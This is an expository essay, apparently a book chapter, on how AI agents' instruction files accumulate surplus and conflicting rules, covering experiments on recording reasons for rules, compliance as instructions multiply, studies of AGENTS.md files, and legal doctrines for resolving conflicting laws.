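The 12 are recent rules that someone will still delete. The file has about 757 rules after 100 edits and about 1,500 after 200. If the hazard stayed at 3 percent at every age, the average rule would last about 33 edits and the file would level off at about 333 rules. A falling hazard does not always produce endless growth. If it fell only in proportion to $1/a$, the hazards would add up to infinity and every rule would eventually be deleted. Chakrabarti also fitted a slowly falling curve of this general kind, but it matched the data less well.

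The median file ends with 39 instructions rather than hundreds because of wholesale rewrites, which the model leaves out. "Never deleted" means nobody removes the rule individually.

The fitted 0.072 is also hard to take literally, because it would mean that only 7 percent of rules are surplus at any age. If a file grows while the work stays the same, the surplus share must rise towards 100 percent. The number probably reflects both how many surplus rules there are and how often maintainers look for rules to delete.

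### The cost of finding out by testing

A maintainer who doesn't know the reason for a rule could remove it and see what breaks, but redundant rules make this test unreliable. Suppose the bookshop's rule 31 forbids changing any library's version without asking a programmer. Removing either rule 23 or rule 31 alone does no harm because the other still prevents the upgrade, so each looks useless. If the maintainer deletes both, the delivery dates can go wrong again.

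Any group of rules might overlap in this way, so a complete audit has to try every combination. With $n$ rules there are $2^n$ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten rules, about 550 billion for the median file of 39 rules, and more than a quintillion for the bookshop's sixty. If the reason for each rule is recorded, the maintainer only needs one lookup per rule. For example, if the notes on rules 23 and 31 both mention the delivery dates, the maintainer can see that one of them has to stay.

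Only finding the smallest possible set of rules requires an exponential number of tests. Chakrabarti presents them as necessary for safe deletion, but a maintainer can instead remove one rule, check the results and test the next rule on the shortened file. This prevents the deletion of both rule 23 and rule 31, because the results will get worse when the second is removed. The method takes $n$ tests, each repeated enough times to allow for the model's randomness. The file may not end up as short as possible, but nothing that the tests cover gets worse. Removal tests also have difficulties, especially with rules for rare situations.

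### An experiment with hidden requirements

Chakrabarti gave some maintainers a record of past reasons and withheld it from others. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of writing requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Chakrabarti hid the constraints, which left the executor with a vague task, and a maintainer had to discover them and write rules for them.

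In each round, the executor did the task and a program checked two of the hidden constraints. A new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds saw the result and could add or delete rules but not reword them. After a failure, the maintainer learned only the kind of problem, for example that a certain letter did not appear the right number of times.

Some maintainers saw only the current rules. Others also wrote and read a note on each rule. The executor never saw these notes, which recorded the failure that led to the rule, the maintainer's guess about the requirement, what would disprove it, and which guesses had already failed. In one task, a rule required the executor to use the letter "e" exactly eight times in a haiku about Ireland. Its note listed six, seven, ten and fifteen as counts that earlier maintainers had tried without success. Without that list, each new maintainer might try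 them again.

After 51 rounds in 184 tasks, the files without notes were on average 211.3 percent larger than the benchmark's own instructions, compared with 1.4 percent for the files with notes. The files averaged 6.6 rules without notes and 2.2 with them. Maintainers without notes also made nearly three times as many wholesale rewrites, although nobody had suggested any.

Both groups satisfied 44.0 percent of the hidden constraints, up from less than a quarter at the start, compared with 85.6 percent for the benchmark's own instructions. The files with notes had the right number of rules, but they were not the minimum cover because many of those rules were wrong or missed their target.

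Chakrabarti then used shorter runs of 15 rounds to separate the effects of writing notes from those of reading them. The table compares the final files with a trimmed version of the benchmark's instructions, which averages 1.8 rules.

| Maintainer's notes | Rules at the end | Size beyond the trimmed version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | +56.0% |
| Written, but never read | 2.4 | +35.9% |
| Taken from unrelated tasks | 1.8 | −0.2% |
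| Written and read | 2.0 | +12.7% |

Writing a note that nobody reads still gives almost half the benefit, perhaps because having to state a guess discourages careless additions. File size can be a misleading measure of success. In the third row, irrelevant notes produced the shortest files, but compliance was 5.1 percentage points lower than with the maintainer's own notes. Apparently almost any note can prompt a maintainer to delete rules, but only a relevant one helps it choose which to delete.

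When maintainers wrote free-form notes instead of the structured note, the files grew as large as with no notes. In an earlier version of the experiment, free-form notes did worse than none because they recorded what maintainers had tried but not how it turned out, so later maintainers carried on with failing ideas. Chakrabarti also reports that leaving out individual parts of the structured note does harm, but those differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

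### Stronger maintainers add more

To see whether the problem disappears as models improve, Chakrabarti repeated the 15-round experiment with three Anthropic models of different strengths as the maintainer, keeping the weakest as the executor throughout.

| Maintainer | Excess size without notes | Excess size with notes | Change in compliance from notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +68% | −3% | −1.8 points |
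| Sonnet 5 | +207% | +18% | +2.9 points |
| Opus 5 | +572% | +221% | +8.3 points |

Stronger maintainers accumulated more rules and benefited more from the notes, though only Opus 5's gain in compliance was clearly larger than chance. Even with notes, Opus 5 ended with more than three times as many rules as the benchmark's instructions, so recorded reasons slowed the accumulation but did not prevent it. The headline figure of 1.4 percent comes from Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three.

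Two other tests used more realistic requirements, with a language model judging compliance. On requests from real users, notes reduced the excess from 38.5 to 14.5 percent. On coding conventions, the files without notes had almost no excess after six rounds, and those with notes were about a third smaller than the reference instructions. Chakrabarti also adapted two existing methods for maintaining an agent's notes, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, to the same tasks. Both produced larger files than maintainers without notes did, though their designers had meant them for optional advice, not binding rules.

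### Pruning real instruction files

The last test used eleven real instruction files that their maintainers had completely rewritten. Few real rules come with reasons. Only 0.9 percent of the instructions in the field data contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". A model therefore read each project's history up to the rewrite and reconstructed a note giving the reason for each rule. Sonnet 5 then pruned the old file once with the notes and once without. An executor carried out later tasks from the same projects under each version, and two other models judged how well it followed the instructions that the project had kept.

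| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without notes | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with notes | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti reports that notes improved compliance by 17.7 percent, which is the relative difference between the last two rows. Compared with leaving the file alone, the improvement is only 2.1 points. The more useful result may be that uninformed pruning lost 4.5 points of compliance while removing just 6 percent of the instructions. Pruning with the notes removed more instructions without that loss.

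This was a single round of pruning on a few files, and the two judges often disagreed about whether an instruction applied. Still, it suggests that a forgotten reason can sometimes be recovered. Poole identified Symeonis from medieval records, and a software project's records are far better.

The main experiment also omits much of what makes real files difficult. Its tasks had two or three constraints that never changed and came up constantly, whereas a real file may hold a rule for something that happens only once a year.

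### When the recorded reason is wrong

A recorded reason can be false. Twyne's story about the monastery was in print for three centuries before Poole corrected it, and Poole also made a mistake. He linked the pardon of Symeonis to the university's departure from Oxford in 1264, but according to the Bodleian's account, the king had sent the university away two weeks before issuing the pardon.

In one of Chakrabarti's own examples, a maintainer added a rule against cutting off responses, with a note that the previous response had stopped in mid-sentence. But the program that ran the experiment shortened responses before showing them to the maintainer, so the executor may have written a complete one. The note makes the rule look well founded, even though the rule, like the castling guard in Wang and colleagues' experiment, may address a failure that never happened.

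The reason for a rule can also go out of date while the rule stays in place, just as comments in code often stop matching the code they describe. The bookshop's note that "the new date library shows deliveries a day early" was true when the programmer reversed the upgrade, but the library's next release may fix the problem. A better note would record which version failed and that the ban can be lifted once a later version passes a test on delivery dates. The maintainer could then check the reason instead of trusting the note. Claude Code stamps auto memory notes with the time of their last change, which helps to identify old ones, but a recent edit doesn't show that anyone checked the claim. Partly because reasons can be wrong, Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting rules that concern safety.

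Deletions need recorded reasons too. In *Chesterton's Missing Fence*, Jason Crawford reverses the original argument and says that people who do not know why someone took a fence down should not be quick to put it back. In Chakrabarti's field data, about 60 percent of the added rules that repeated an earlier one restored something that a wholesale rewrite had removed. Some of those rules were probably worth restoring, but without a record of why they were removed, the next maintainer cannot tell which.

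### Where to keep the reason

In Claude Code, such notes can already go in HTML comments, which are normally used for text hidden from readers of a web page. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code removes these comments from CLAUDE.md before passing the file to the model, provided they are in their own blocks and outside code samples. The comments remain visible when the agent opens the file directly, for instance to edit it. The agent can therefore work without the reasons and read them when it maintains the file. Claude Code's command for trimming the file is also meant to keep rationale while cutting facts that the agent could work out from the software.

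Lawmakers also choose between putting the reason inside the rule and keeping it alongside. A *purpose clause* is part of the statute. Erskine May, the standard guide to UK parliamentary procedure, gives the example of the Legal Aid Bill of 1987, to which Parliament added a clause stating the bill's purpose before all the other clauses. New Zealand's drafting guidance, *Designing purpose provisions and statements of principle*, explains that such clauses help readers apply the law and can give officials a basis for assessing how well it works. It also advises drafters to use them sparingly and keep them consistent with the rest of the statute, since a purpose clause that conflicts with another provision gives readers conflicting instructions.

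According to *Explanatory Notes*, a page on the UK's official legislation website, government departments have written explanatory notes for nearly all public Acts since 1999 to explain what each Act sets out to achieve. The Lord Chancellor's Department wrote in its notes to a 1999 Act on contracts that they "do not form part of the Act" and that Parliament has not endorsed them. Such notes can still affect what the law means. *Statutory interpretation* quotes a 2022 judgment in which the UK Supreme Court said that material outside an Act sometimes reveals an ambiguity in words that had seemed clear.

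Explanatory notes resemble Claude Code's hidden comments, except that judges may read the notes while they apply the law. Chakrabarti tested the equivalent by showing the maintainers' notes to the executor as well. The files grew about 28 percent larger and compliance did not improve. But those tasks had strict format requirements, and a reason adds little to such rules. An executor that has to apply rule 23 to an urgent security fix for the date library is more like a judge. If it can see that the rule exists to protect delivery dates, it can propose the upgrade along with a test for them. If it sees only the ban, it has to either break the rule or leave the shop vulnerable.

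## When there are too many instructions

An instruction set is bloated only if it contains rules beyond the minimum cover, so a long one is not necessarily bloated. A payments company that operates in thirty countries may need 300 rules, and a file with exactly those 300 has no bloat. The minimum cover depends partly on what else the agent can read. A rule that repeats the project's documentation is redundant while the agent can read that documentation, but may be needed if the documentation is deleted.

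Surplus rules cause three problems. The most obvious is the extra reading, since in a session of forty replies the model processes each line of the instruction file forty times. A model with more rules to follow may also break some that it would otherwise have kept. Following a surplus rule can also lead the model to do work that nobody needed. Necessary rules can cause the first two problems as well, but deleting them means losing their benefits.

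### Correct rules that are not worth keeping

AI researchers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when some programs began to write their own rules. PRODIGY solved planning problems, such as stacking blocks or scheduling jobs in a workshop, by searching through possible steps. After a search, it worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into a rule for later searches. Each rule followed logically from the program's description of its domain. A correct rule could still slow the program down, because PRODIGY had to check whether the rule applied each time it made the relevant kind of decision.

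Steven Minton, who developed PRODIGY's learning method, identified this as the *utility problem*. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, put the condition for a useful rule simply: the total benefit of applying it must exceed the total cost of checking whether it applies. If $s$ is the average saving when the rule applies, $f$ is how often it applies and $c$ is the average cost of checking it, the rule's utility is

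$$U = s f - c$$

Suppose the bookshop's rule 37 correctly explains how to rebuild the table of Canadian shipping rates. It is 120 tokens long, and the agent's model produces forty replies in a typical session, so the model processes 4,800 tokens of rule 37 per session. The rates change once in 200 sessions, and the rule then saves the agent 200,000 tokens of searching. Per session,

$$U = 200{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{200} - 4{,}800 = -3{,}800 \text{ tokens}$$

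The shop would use fewer tokens without the rule, even though the rule is right and occasionally very helpful.

Whether rule 37 is worth keeping depends on how it is delivered. If the shop attaches it to the file of shipping rates, and the agent opens that file in one session out of twenty, the agent reads at most 240 tokens per session on average because of the rule, and the rule's utility becomes positive. Turning the rule into a skill would hardly help, because the skill's description would be almost as long as the rule. Many providers also charge less for text that the model has recently processed. If the discount is 90 percent, rule 37 is barely worth keeping where it is.

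Tokens are a poor unit for measuring the value of some rules. A rule against deleting the customer database might apply once in ten years and still be the most valuable line in the file, because $s$ has to include the damage it prevents. The formula also leaves out any effect a rule has on how well the agent follows the others.

PRODIGY estimated the utility of its rules from experience and discarded those that took more time than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991), it typically kept only about 20 percent. With these rules it solved problems two to three times as fast as without learning, which was close to its speed with hand-written rules. Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with each other, which gives some support to writing rules after failures.

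However, early judgments of a rule's value were unreliable. *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar* (Kennedy and De Jong, 2003) reports that in one domain PRODIGY initially judged 69 rules useful from the examples that had produced them, but measurements in use confirmed only 19. An agent that adds an instruction after one incident makes the same kind of early judgment, usually without any later measurement. Measurement is also difficult because, as Zito-Wolf notes, ineffective rules can be credited with some of the savings that good rules produce.

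### A program with ten thousand rules

Soar, another program that learned as it worked, stored the result of each solved subproblem as a new rule and kept it indefinitely. Researchers expected the time spent checking so many rules to cancel out the benefits. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) tested this with a version of Soar that worked out how to get messages to the right people in an organisation. It started with 1,819 rules and learned another 10,112 while solving 200 problems.

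The researchers were surprised that the effort of matching rules to each situation did not grow as the program learned more rules. The total time per decision started at 1.28 seconds and rose by about 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 rules, for reasons they could not identify. But the program needed fewer decisions to solve later problems, so learning was still useful. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, a later paper on the same problem, reports that improved matching methods made it possible to learn more than a million rules.

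Better machinery therefore greatly reduced the work of checking rules. But Kennedy and De Jong point out that part of the utility problem remained, because additional rules can also give the program more options to consider at each step. In three of the domains they tested, 42 to 54 percent of the learned rules brought no benefit because they were never used again.

A context window of a million tokens is a similar improvement because it makes room for far more instructions. But Soar was guaranteed to apply every rule whose conditions were met, however many others it held, whereas a language model can fail to follow a rule in its window even when the rule plainly applies.

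### Compliance as instructions multiply

In 2025, Jaroslawicz and colleagues introduced IFScale, a benchmark that asks a model to write a business report that includes 10 to 500 specified words. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), even the best of the 20 models included only 68 percent of the words when there were 500. Some models were almost flawless up to a threshold and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily. With 150 to 200 instructions, models missed those late in the list noticeably more often than early ones, which would be a problem for an agent that always adds new rules at the end of its file. The difference faded in longer lists.

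Newer models have the same difficulty. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Five rules were always present, including a word limit, a fixed closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs. The rest required or banned particular words. For three of the models, the table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

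| Rules | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| 20 | 59.4% | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| 40 | 11.9% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 160 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Compliance with each individual rule falls as rules are added, but much more gently than the table suggests, because more rules mean more chances to slip even if the model follows each one as reliably as before. If the model keeps each rule independently with probability $p$, it keeps all $N$ with probability $p^N$. On that assumption, the table puts Sonnet 5's $p$ at about 99.4 percent with ten rules, 98.6 percent with twenty and 96.5 percent with forty. At that last rate, about nine of its 160 essays with eighty rules would have followed every rule, but none did, which suggests that $p$ fell further.

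Part of the decline may come from the task itself. All the rules apply to one short essay, so each extra word that the essay must include leaves less room for everything else. Kutomanov criticises existing benchmarks for not separating the number of instructions from the difficulty of satisfying them together, and offers a test that does. Each rule requires replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, so no rule makes another harder to follow. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 such rules before its accuracy fell below 95 percent. This suggests that there is a limit even when rules don't interfere with each other, but the result covers only one old model.

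*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) studied sets of up to ten instructions and found that growing tension and conflict between them was an important reason why performance declined.

Unlike the rules in these tests, most rules in a real instruction file are irrelevant most of the time. The ban on upgrading the date library, for example, doesn't matter when an agent is correcting a spelling mistake. Sixty standing rules are therefore easier to follow than sixty rules for a single essay, and the number of rules at which models stop producing perfect essays is not a sensible limit for a project's file. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from the instructions of real agent applications, is a closer match. Its instructions average 1,723 words and about twelve constraints, some of which apply only under certain conditions. According to Kutomanov,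 the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30 percent of the instructions.

Length alone seems to do less harm. In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models a catalogue of invented solar systems, guilds and creatures and asked for single facts from it. They answered at least 98 percent of the questions correctly with catalogues of up to about 64,000 tokens, far longer than almost any instruction file. But a model can find a fact about a named solar system by looking for the name. An agent has to notice without such a cue that a rule about changes that affect "only wording" covers the spelling correction it is about to make. In NoLiMa, an earlier benchmark that Kutomanov describes, the question shared no words with the passage that answered it. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models were less than half as accurate as on short texts.

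### Do instruction files help coding agents?

Two studies from early 2026 compared coding agents with and without instruction files, and their results seem to contradict each other. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that the files raised costs without significantly improving success. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with a file finished sooner and wrote less.

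| | Gloaguen and colleagues | Lulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 138 from projects with their own instruction files, 300 from projects without | 124 from projects with their own instruction files |
| Size of the original change | 119 lines on average in the first group, up to 1,973 | At most 100 lines, in at most five files |
| Agents | Claude Code, Codex with two models, Qwen Code | Codex |
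| Files tested | Written by developers or generated by the agent | Written for the project, and covering conventions, structure and a project description |
| Success | No significant change | Not measured |
| Resources | Cost up by about 20% on average | Median time down 29%, median output tokens down 17% |

The studies do not contradict each other on success, because Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the agents' changes were correct. They inspected 50 of the changes, but only to check that the agents had made a serious attempt.

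The disagreement about resources is harder to explain. The studies used different measures, and the cost in dollars includes both the text the model reads and the text it writes. In the Codex study, the median number of input tokens rose by 3 percent even as output fell. But the mean fell by 10 percent, so the different measures can't be the whole explanation. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents took more steps when they had a file.

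Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests that different tasks are borderline for different agents, so studies with different agents can reach different conclusions. Khatri describes the earlier studies as a test of Codex and a test of Claude, but Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex. When they ran it with GPT-5.2, the average cost per task was \$0.38 without the developers' file and \$0.54 with it, though both figures have wide margins of error. The other study used a coding version of the same model, so the choice of agent is unlikely to be the main reason why the studies' conclusions differ.

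A better explanation is that the effect depends on what the files tell the agent to do. In Khatri's experiment, one project's instruction file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than twenty minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This was an exploratory finding from five tasks, and in another project the agent became slightly slower. By contrast, when Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing section from agent-generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21 percent on one set of tasks and 16 percent on the other, with no significant change in success. Advice about testing can therefore reduce or increase an agent's work, and the result of a study that averages over whole files depends on its mix of rules. Task size probably also matters, because a warning that saves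 ten minutes makes more difference to a short job.

The extra cost in the larger study came from agents following the instructions in their files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Agents with a file also ran more tests, searched more of the project and did more reasoning. If this extra work was unnecessary, the instructions were a distraction, but the study can't show that it always was. Its tests check whether the software works, not whether the agent followed the project's conventions, so a rule that requires uv may be what the developers need and still have no effect on the success rate.

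Neither study measured the effect of bloat, because both compared a whole file with no file. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between a file's length and either success or cost, though their longest developer-written file had only about 2,000 words. Agent-generated files did not improve success in ordinary conditions, but when the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, the same kind of file raised success by 2.7 percent on average. Most of the content in those files was apparently unnecessary only because the agent could read it elsewhere.

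To find out why instruction files did not raise success, Khatri examined attempts that had narrowly failed. The agents usually knew the relevant facts about the project but made a programming error or chose the wrong design. In 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, the success rate did not differ detectably between agents with no guidance, those with the full instruction file and those with reference pages they could open when needed. The experiment had only 17 tasks, so it could have missed an effect of ten percentage points or more.

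### Common faults in instruction files

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, examined the instruction files of 100 popular open-source projects. Programmers use *smell* for a sign of a likely problem. The researchers collected six from articles of advice, then looked for them with simple counts and a language model, whose findings one of them checked by hand.

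| Smell | Meaning | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | The file repeats style rules that a program already enforces | 58 |
| Context bloat | The file has 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Skill leakage | The file holds instructions for rare tasks, which belong in a skill | 29 |
| Init fossilization | Nobody has changed the file since its creation | 24 |
| Conflicting instructions | Two instructions contradict each other | 16 |
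| Blind reference | The file points to a document without explaining why to read it | 14 |

The counts exclude cases that the manual check rejected. At least one smell appeared in 91 of the files, although that total depends on how strictly one defines a smell.

In the study, "context bloat" refers only to length. The threshold of 200 lines comes from Anthropic's advice, and a file may exceed it without containing any unnecessary rules. Lint leakage is closer to bloat as defined here. If a formatting program already corrects all indentation, the project gets the same result whether or not the instruction file mentions indentation. Even then, a rule might save the agent a correction, so the only way to be sure it is unnecessary is to compare results with and without it.

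The longest file, from the javascript-obfuscator project, had 1,477 lines, including a 22-line section on the product's features that dos Santos and colleagues consider more suitable for the README. The maintainers of Google's adk-python later moved a style guide from the instruction file into a skill, as the catalogue would recommend. The study measured how common these smells are but did not test whether any of them makes agents perform worse.

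### Estimates for regulation

The best-known estimate of the economic cost of accumulated regulation comes from *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2020) by Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto. They fitted a model of how regulation affects firms' investment to counts of regulatory restrictions and data on 22 US industries from 1977 to 2012. The model implies that the growth of regulation since 1980 slowed US economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year, and that the economy would have been about 25 percent larger in 2012, or roughly \$4 trillion, if the number of restrictions had stayed at its 1980 level.

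That figure depends heavily on the model, because nobody can observe the American economy of 2012 under the rules of 1980. Counting restrictions also gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a ban on an entire product. The estimate doesn't compare costs with benefits, because economic output leaves out much of what regulation is meant to provide, such as cleaner air and fewer deaths at work. Nathan Goldschlag and Alexander Tabarrok used similar counts and concluded in 2018 that federal regulation did little to explain why Americans were starting fewer businesses.

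The estimate, like a page count, includes necessary rules as well as surplus ones. Like a study comparing coding agents with and without an instruction file, it can suggest how much of a burden the whole body of rules is, but not how much of that burden comes from the surplus.

### Would better models make bloat harmless?

Cheaper tokens and larger context windows reduce the burden of reading instructions, much as better matching did for Soar. More capable models also follow more rules at once. In Eliav's test, Sonnet 5 did better than Haiku 4.5 with ten, twenty and forty rules, although neither wrote a perfect essay with eighty. None of the five models tested was its developer's strongest, so the limit is probably higher for the best current models.

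But instruction sets may grow to fill the extra capacity. In Chakrabarti's experiments, the strongest maintainer accumulated the most surplus rules. More capable agents also don't reliably write more useful files. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave weaker agents files written by stronger ones, success rose by 2 percent on one set of tasks and fell by 3 percent on the other.

Distraction could even get worse, because a model that follows instructions more faithfully will also follow the unnecessary ones. With developer-written files, GPT-5.2 used 20 percent more reasoning tokens than without them, while the smaller GPT-5.1 mini used only 2 percent more. An agent that follows rules more closely would also be less likely to install a security fix that rule 23 forbids.

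## Instructions that contradict each other

The bookshop's file also contains rule 52, "Install security fixes on the day they come out." For months, this rule doesn't conflict with rule 23. Then the developers of the date library fix a security hole, but only in a new version. The agent must either upgrade the library and break rule 23, or leave the hole open and break rule 52.

Two instructions *contradict* each other if both apply to the same situation and no action satisfies both. If $C_r(s)$ is the set of actions that comply with rule $r$ in situation $s$, then rules $p$ and $q$ contradict each other in $s$ when both apply there and

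$$C_p(s) \cap C_q(s) = \varnothing$$

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), which describes a benchmark of conflicting instructions, uses nearly the same test. "Respond in English" and "Respond in French" pass it, but constraints too vague to have a clear opposite do not.

Redundancy and tension can both look like contradiction. Two rules are *redundant* if obeying one already satisfies the other. Two aims are in *tension* if doing better on one means doing somewhat worse on the other. "Keep changes small" and "fix the cause of a fault, not just the symptom" are in tension, but an agent can usually find a repair that does reasonably well on both. Whether a pair is in tension or in contradiction can depend on how exact the wording is. Annotators for *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark by He, Zhang and colleagues, had to revise pairs such as a requirement that an email be 150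 to 200 words and a requirement that it be "brief", because "brief" sets no definite limit.

A general rule and its exception are compatible if the text marks the exception, for example with "unless". A new rule may also have replaced an old one that is still in the file. The two contradict each other, but the new rule is the one to follow because only it states what the work now requires.

Four pairs from the bookshop show the differences:

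| Rules | When no action satisfies both | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 23: Do not upgrade the date library. 31: Do not change any library's version without asking a programmer. | Never | Redundancy |
| 2: Run the full test suite before every commit. 48: If a change affects only wording, commit it without running the tests. | At every change of wording | Contradiction, probably an unmarked exception |
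| 9: Install packages with npm. 55: Install packages with pnpm. | At every installation | Contradiction, because the shop switched tools and kept the old rule |
| 23: Do not upgrade the date library. 52: Install security fixes on the day they come out. | When a fix exists only in a new version of the date library | Contradiction in a rare case |

Rules 23 and 31 stay compatible even if a programmer approves an upgrade. Approval allows the upgrade but doesn't require it, so an agent that doesn't upgrade the library still follows both rules.

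Three rules can also conflict when no two of them do. Suppose rule 41 requires the agent to release every repair on the day a customer reports the fault, rule 44 requires a programmer's approval before each release, and rule 57 forbids contacting the programmers at weekends. If a customer reports a fault on a Saturday, the agent can follow any two of these rules but not all three. It can release the repair without approval, which breaks rule 44. It can ask a programmer and then release the repair, which breaks rule 57, or wait until Monday, which breaks rule 41.

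*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) calls such a group a *minimal conflict*, meaning that the whole group is incompatible but every smaller part of it is compatible. The paper is about situations that must share one response rather than about rules, but its example has the same structure, with asking, declining and assisting as the options. The paper proves that a minimal conflict cannot have more members than there are options. The same limit holds for rules, because when a group of rules forbids every option, one rule forbidding each option is enough to cause the conflict.

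### Too many combinations to check

A file with $n$ rules contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The median file in Chakrabarti's field data, with 39 rules, has 741 pairs, and a file with 200 rules has 19,900. There are also 9,139 groups of three in the shorter file and 1,313,400 in the longer one. The limit on the size of a minimal conflict helps little, because a coding agent has far more than three options. Reading each pair once can also miss conflicts, because rules 23 and 52 look compatible until someone thinks of the one situation in which they clash.

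Tools that look for contradictions therefore skip most pairs. The method in *Beyond Similarity* (2026) compares only rules that share a category tag. *SkillFusion* (2026) compares constraints of the same type and overlapping scope, plus some pairs whose type or scope is uncertain. In its tests, these made up 7.8 to 19.0 percent of the possible pairs. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, examined Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic builds into the agent. Mason divided its 1,490 lines into 56 blocks and reduced about 15,680 possible checks to between 100 and 200.

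That search found four direct contradictions, all of the same kind. A general section told the agent to "ALWAYS use" TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a to-do list, while the instructions for committing code and proposing changes said "NEVER use TodoWrite". Mason infers that different teams wrote these parts, or wrote them at different times. The search also found 13 requirements that appeared in two or three places with slightly different wording. These duplicates could become contradictions if someone edits one copy but not the others.

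Mason judges that a simple program comparing scope and wording could have caught 20 of the 21 problems in this part of the study, but the search covered only kinds of conflict for which Mason had written a check. *SHACR* (2026) shows that such methods can miss many conflicts. It reports 88 conflicts among 203 smart-home automation rules, and only 38 were direct contradictions between the actions that two rules required. The other 50 depended on what the rules meant or on their physical effects in the house, and the two methods that read only the rule text found none of them.

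### How law chooses between conflicting rules

Legislatures don't check their statutes pair by pair either. Courts deal with conflicts as cases bring them up, and they normally begin by looking for a reading under which both laws can stand. If there is none, three old principles help them choose:

- The higher rule prevails over the lower (*lex superior*). An agency gets its power to regulate from a statute, so it cannot use that power to override the statute.
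- The later rule prevails over the earlier (*lex posterior*). A legislature may change its mind, and its latest decision is the one that counts.
- The more specific rule prevails over the more general (*lex specialis*). Whoever wrote the specific rule was presumably thinking of this kind of case, and treating it as an exception leaves the general rule in force elsewhere.

A later statute can cancel an earlier one without mentioning it, which lawyers call *implied repeal*. In *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), a British property company relied on a 1919 Act about compensation for compulsory purchase, which was worded to override inconsistent provisions. The Court of Appeal applied the less generous terms of a 1925 Act, because Parliament cannot bind its successors. Courts are still reluctant to find an implied repeal, because they assume that a legislature that wants to abolish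 a law will usually say so.

The principles sometimes disagree. A US law of 1934 gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and a law of 1972 banned racial discrimination in most federal employment. The later law would have ended the preference, but the earlier one was more specific. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court found no sign that Congress meant to repeal the preference and kept it. In *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), an English court put rank above date, holding that certain Acts have constitutional status and that a later ordinary Act cannot repeal them by implication.

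### What carries over to an agent's file

The later-rule principle assumes that the newer rule was carefully considered, as a new Act is through debates and votes. This is often untrue of rules in an agent's file. The bookshop's agent, for example, added rule 48 after a single complaint. If the later rule always prevailed, each unreviewed reaction to an incident would override whatever the programmers had carefully decided. Maintainers also sometimes rearrange files, so a rule's position is a poor guide to its age.

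The principle does work for rules 9 and 55, because the shop changed its decision. In *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software agents' memory, an agent is supposed to use a fact that supersedes an older one, but to resolve conflicts between sources by an established order of authority rather than by recency.

The principle that the more specific rule prevails carries over better, since even the author of a hasty rule had some particular case in mind. But it would also let rule 48 prevail over rule 2, whether or not the exception was a good idea. It doesn't resolve the conflict between rules 23 and 52, because one is specific about the library and the other about the reason for the change. The higher-rule principle would favour rule 2, which the programmers wrote, over the agent's own rule 48, but it works only if the file records who has authority over what.

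Of the legal doctrines for resolving conflicts, implied repeal, in which a newer law overrides an older one it contradicts, transfers least well to an agent's instruction file. A court publishes its decision so that later courts can follow it, but when a model chooses between two contradictory lines, the file stays the same and the next session has to choose again. A maintainer can avoid this by deleting the old line in the same edit that adds the new one, which lawyers call express repeal.

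### What models do with conflicting instructions

Claude Code has no general rule for choosing between contradictory instructions. Anthropic tells users that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". A user's personal rules load before the project's rules, but neither set overrides the other, and Claude may follow either.

Experiments suggest that the choice is less random than that, at least in some models. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models tasks with instructions that no reply could satisfy together. In one task, five instructions each required a different style of capitalisation and punctuation for the same field names. The researchers changed only where each instruction appeared, not its wording. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed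 either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23 and 63 percent.

If Claude Code's model behaved like those in the study, it would usually follow an older line in an instruction file over a correction at the bottom that contradicts it, which is the opposite of the later-rule principle. This is a guess, because the study used short, artificial instructions and tested no Claude models.

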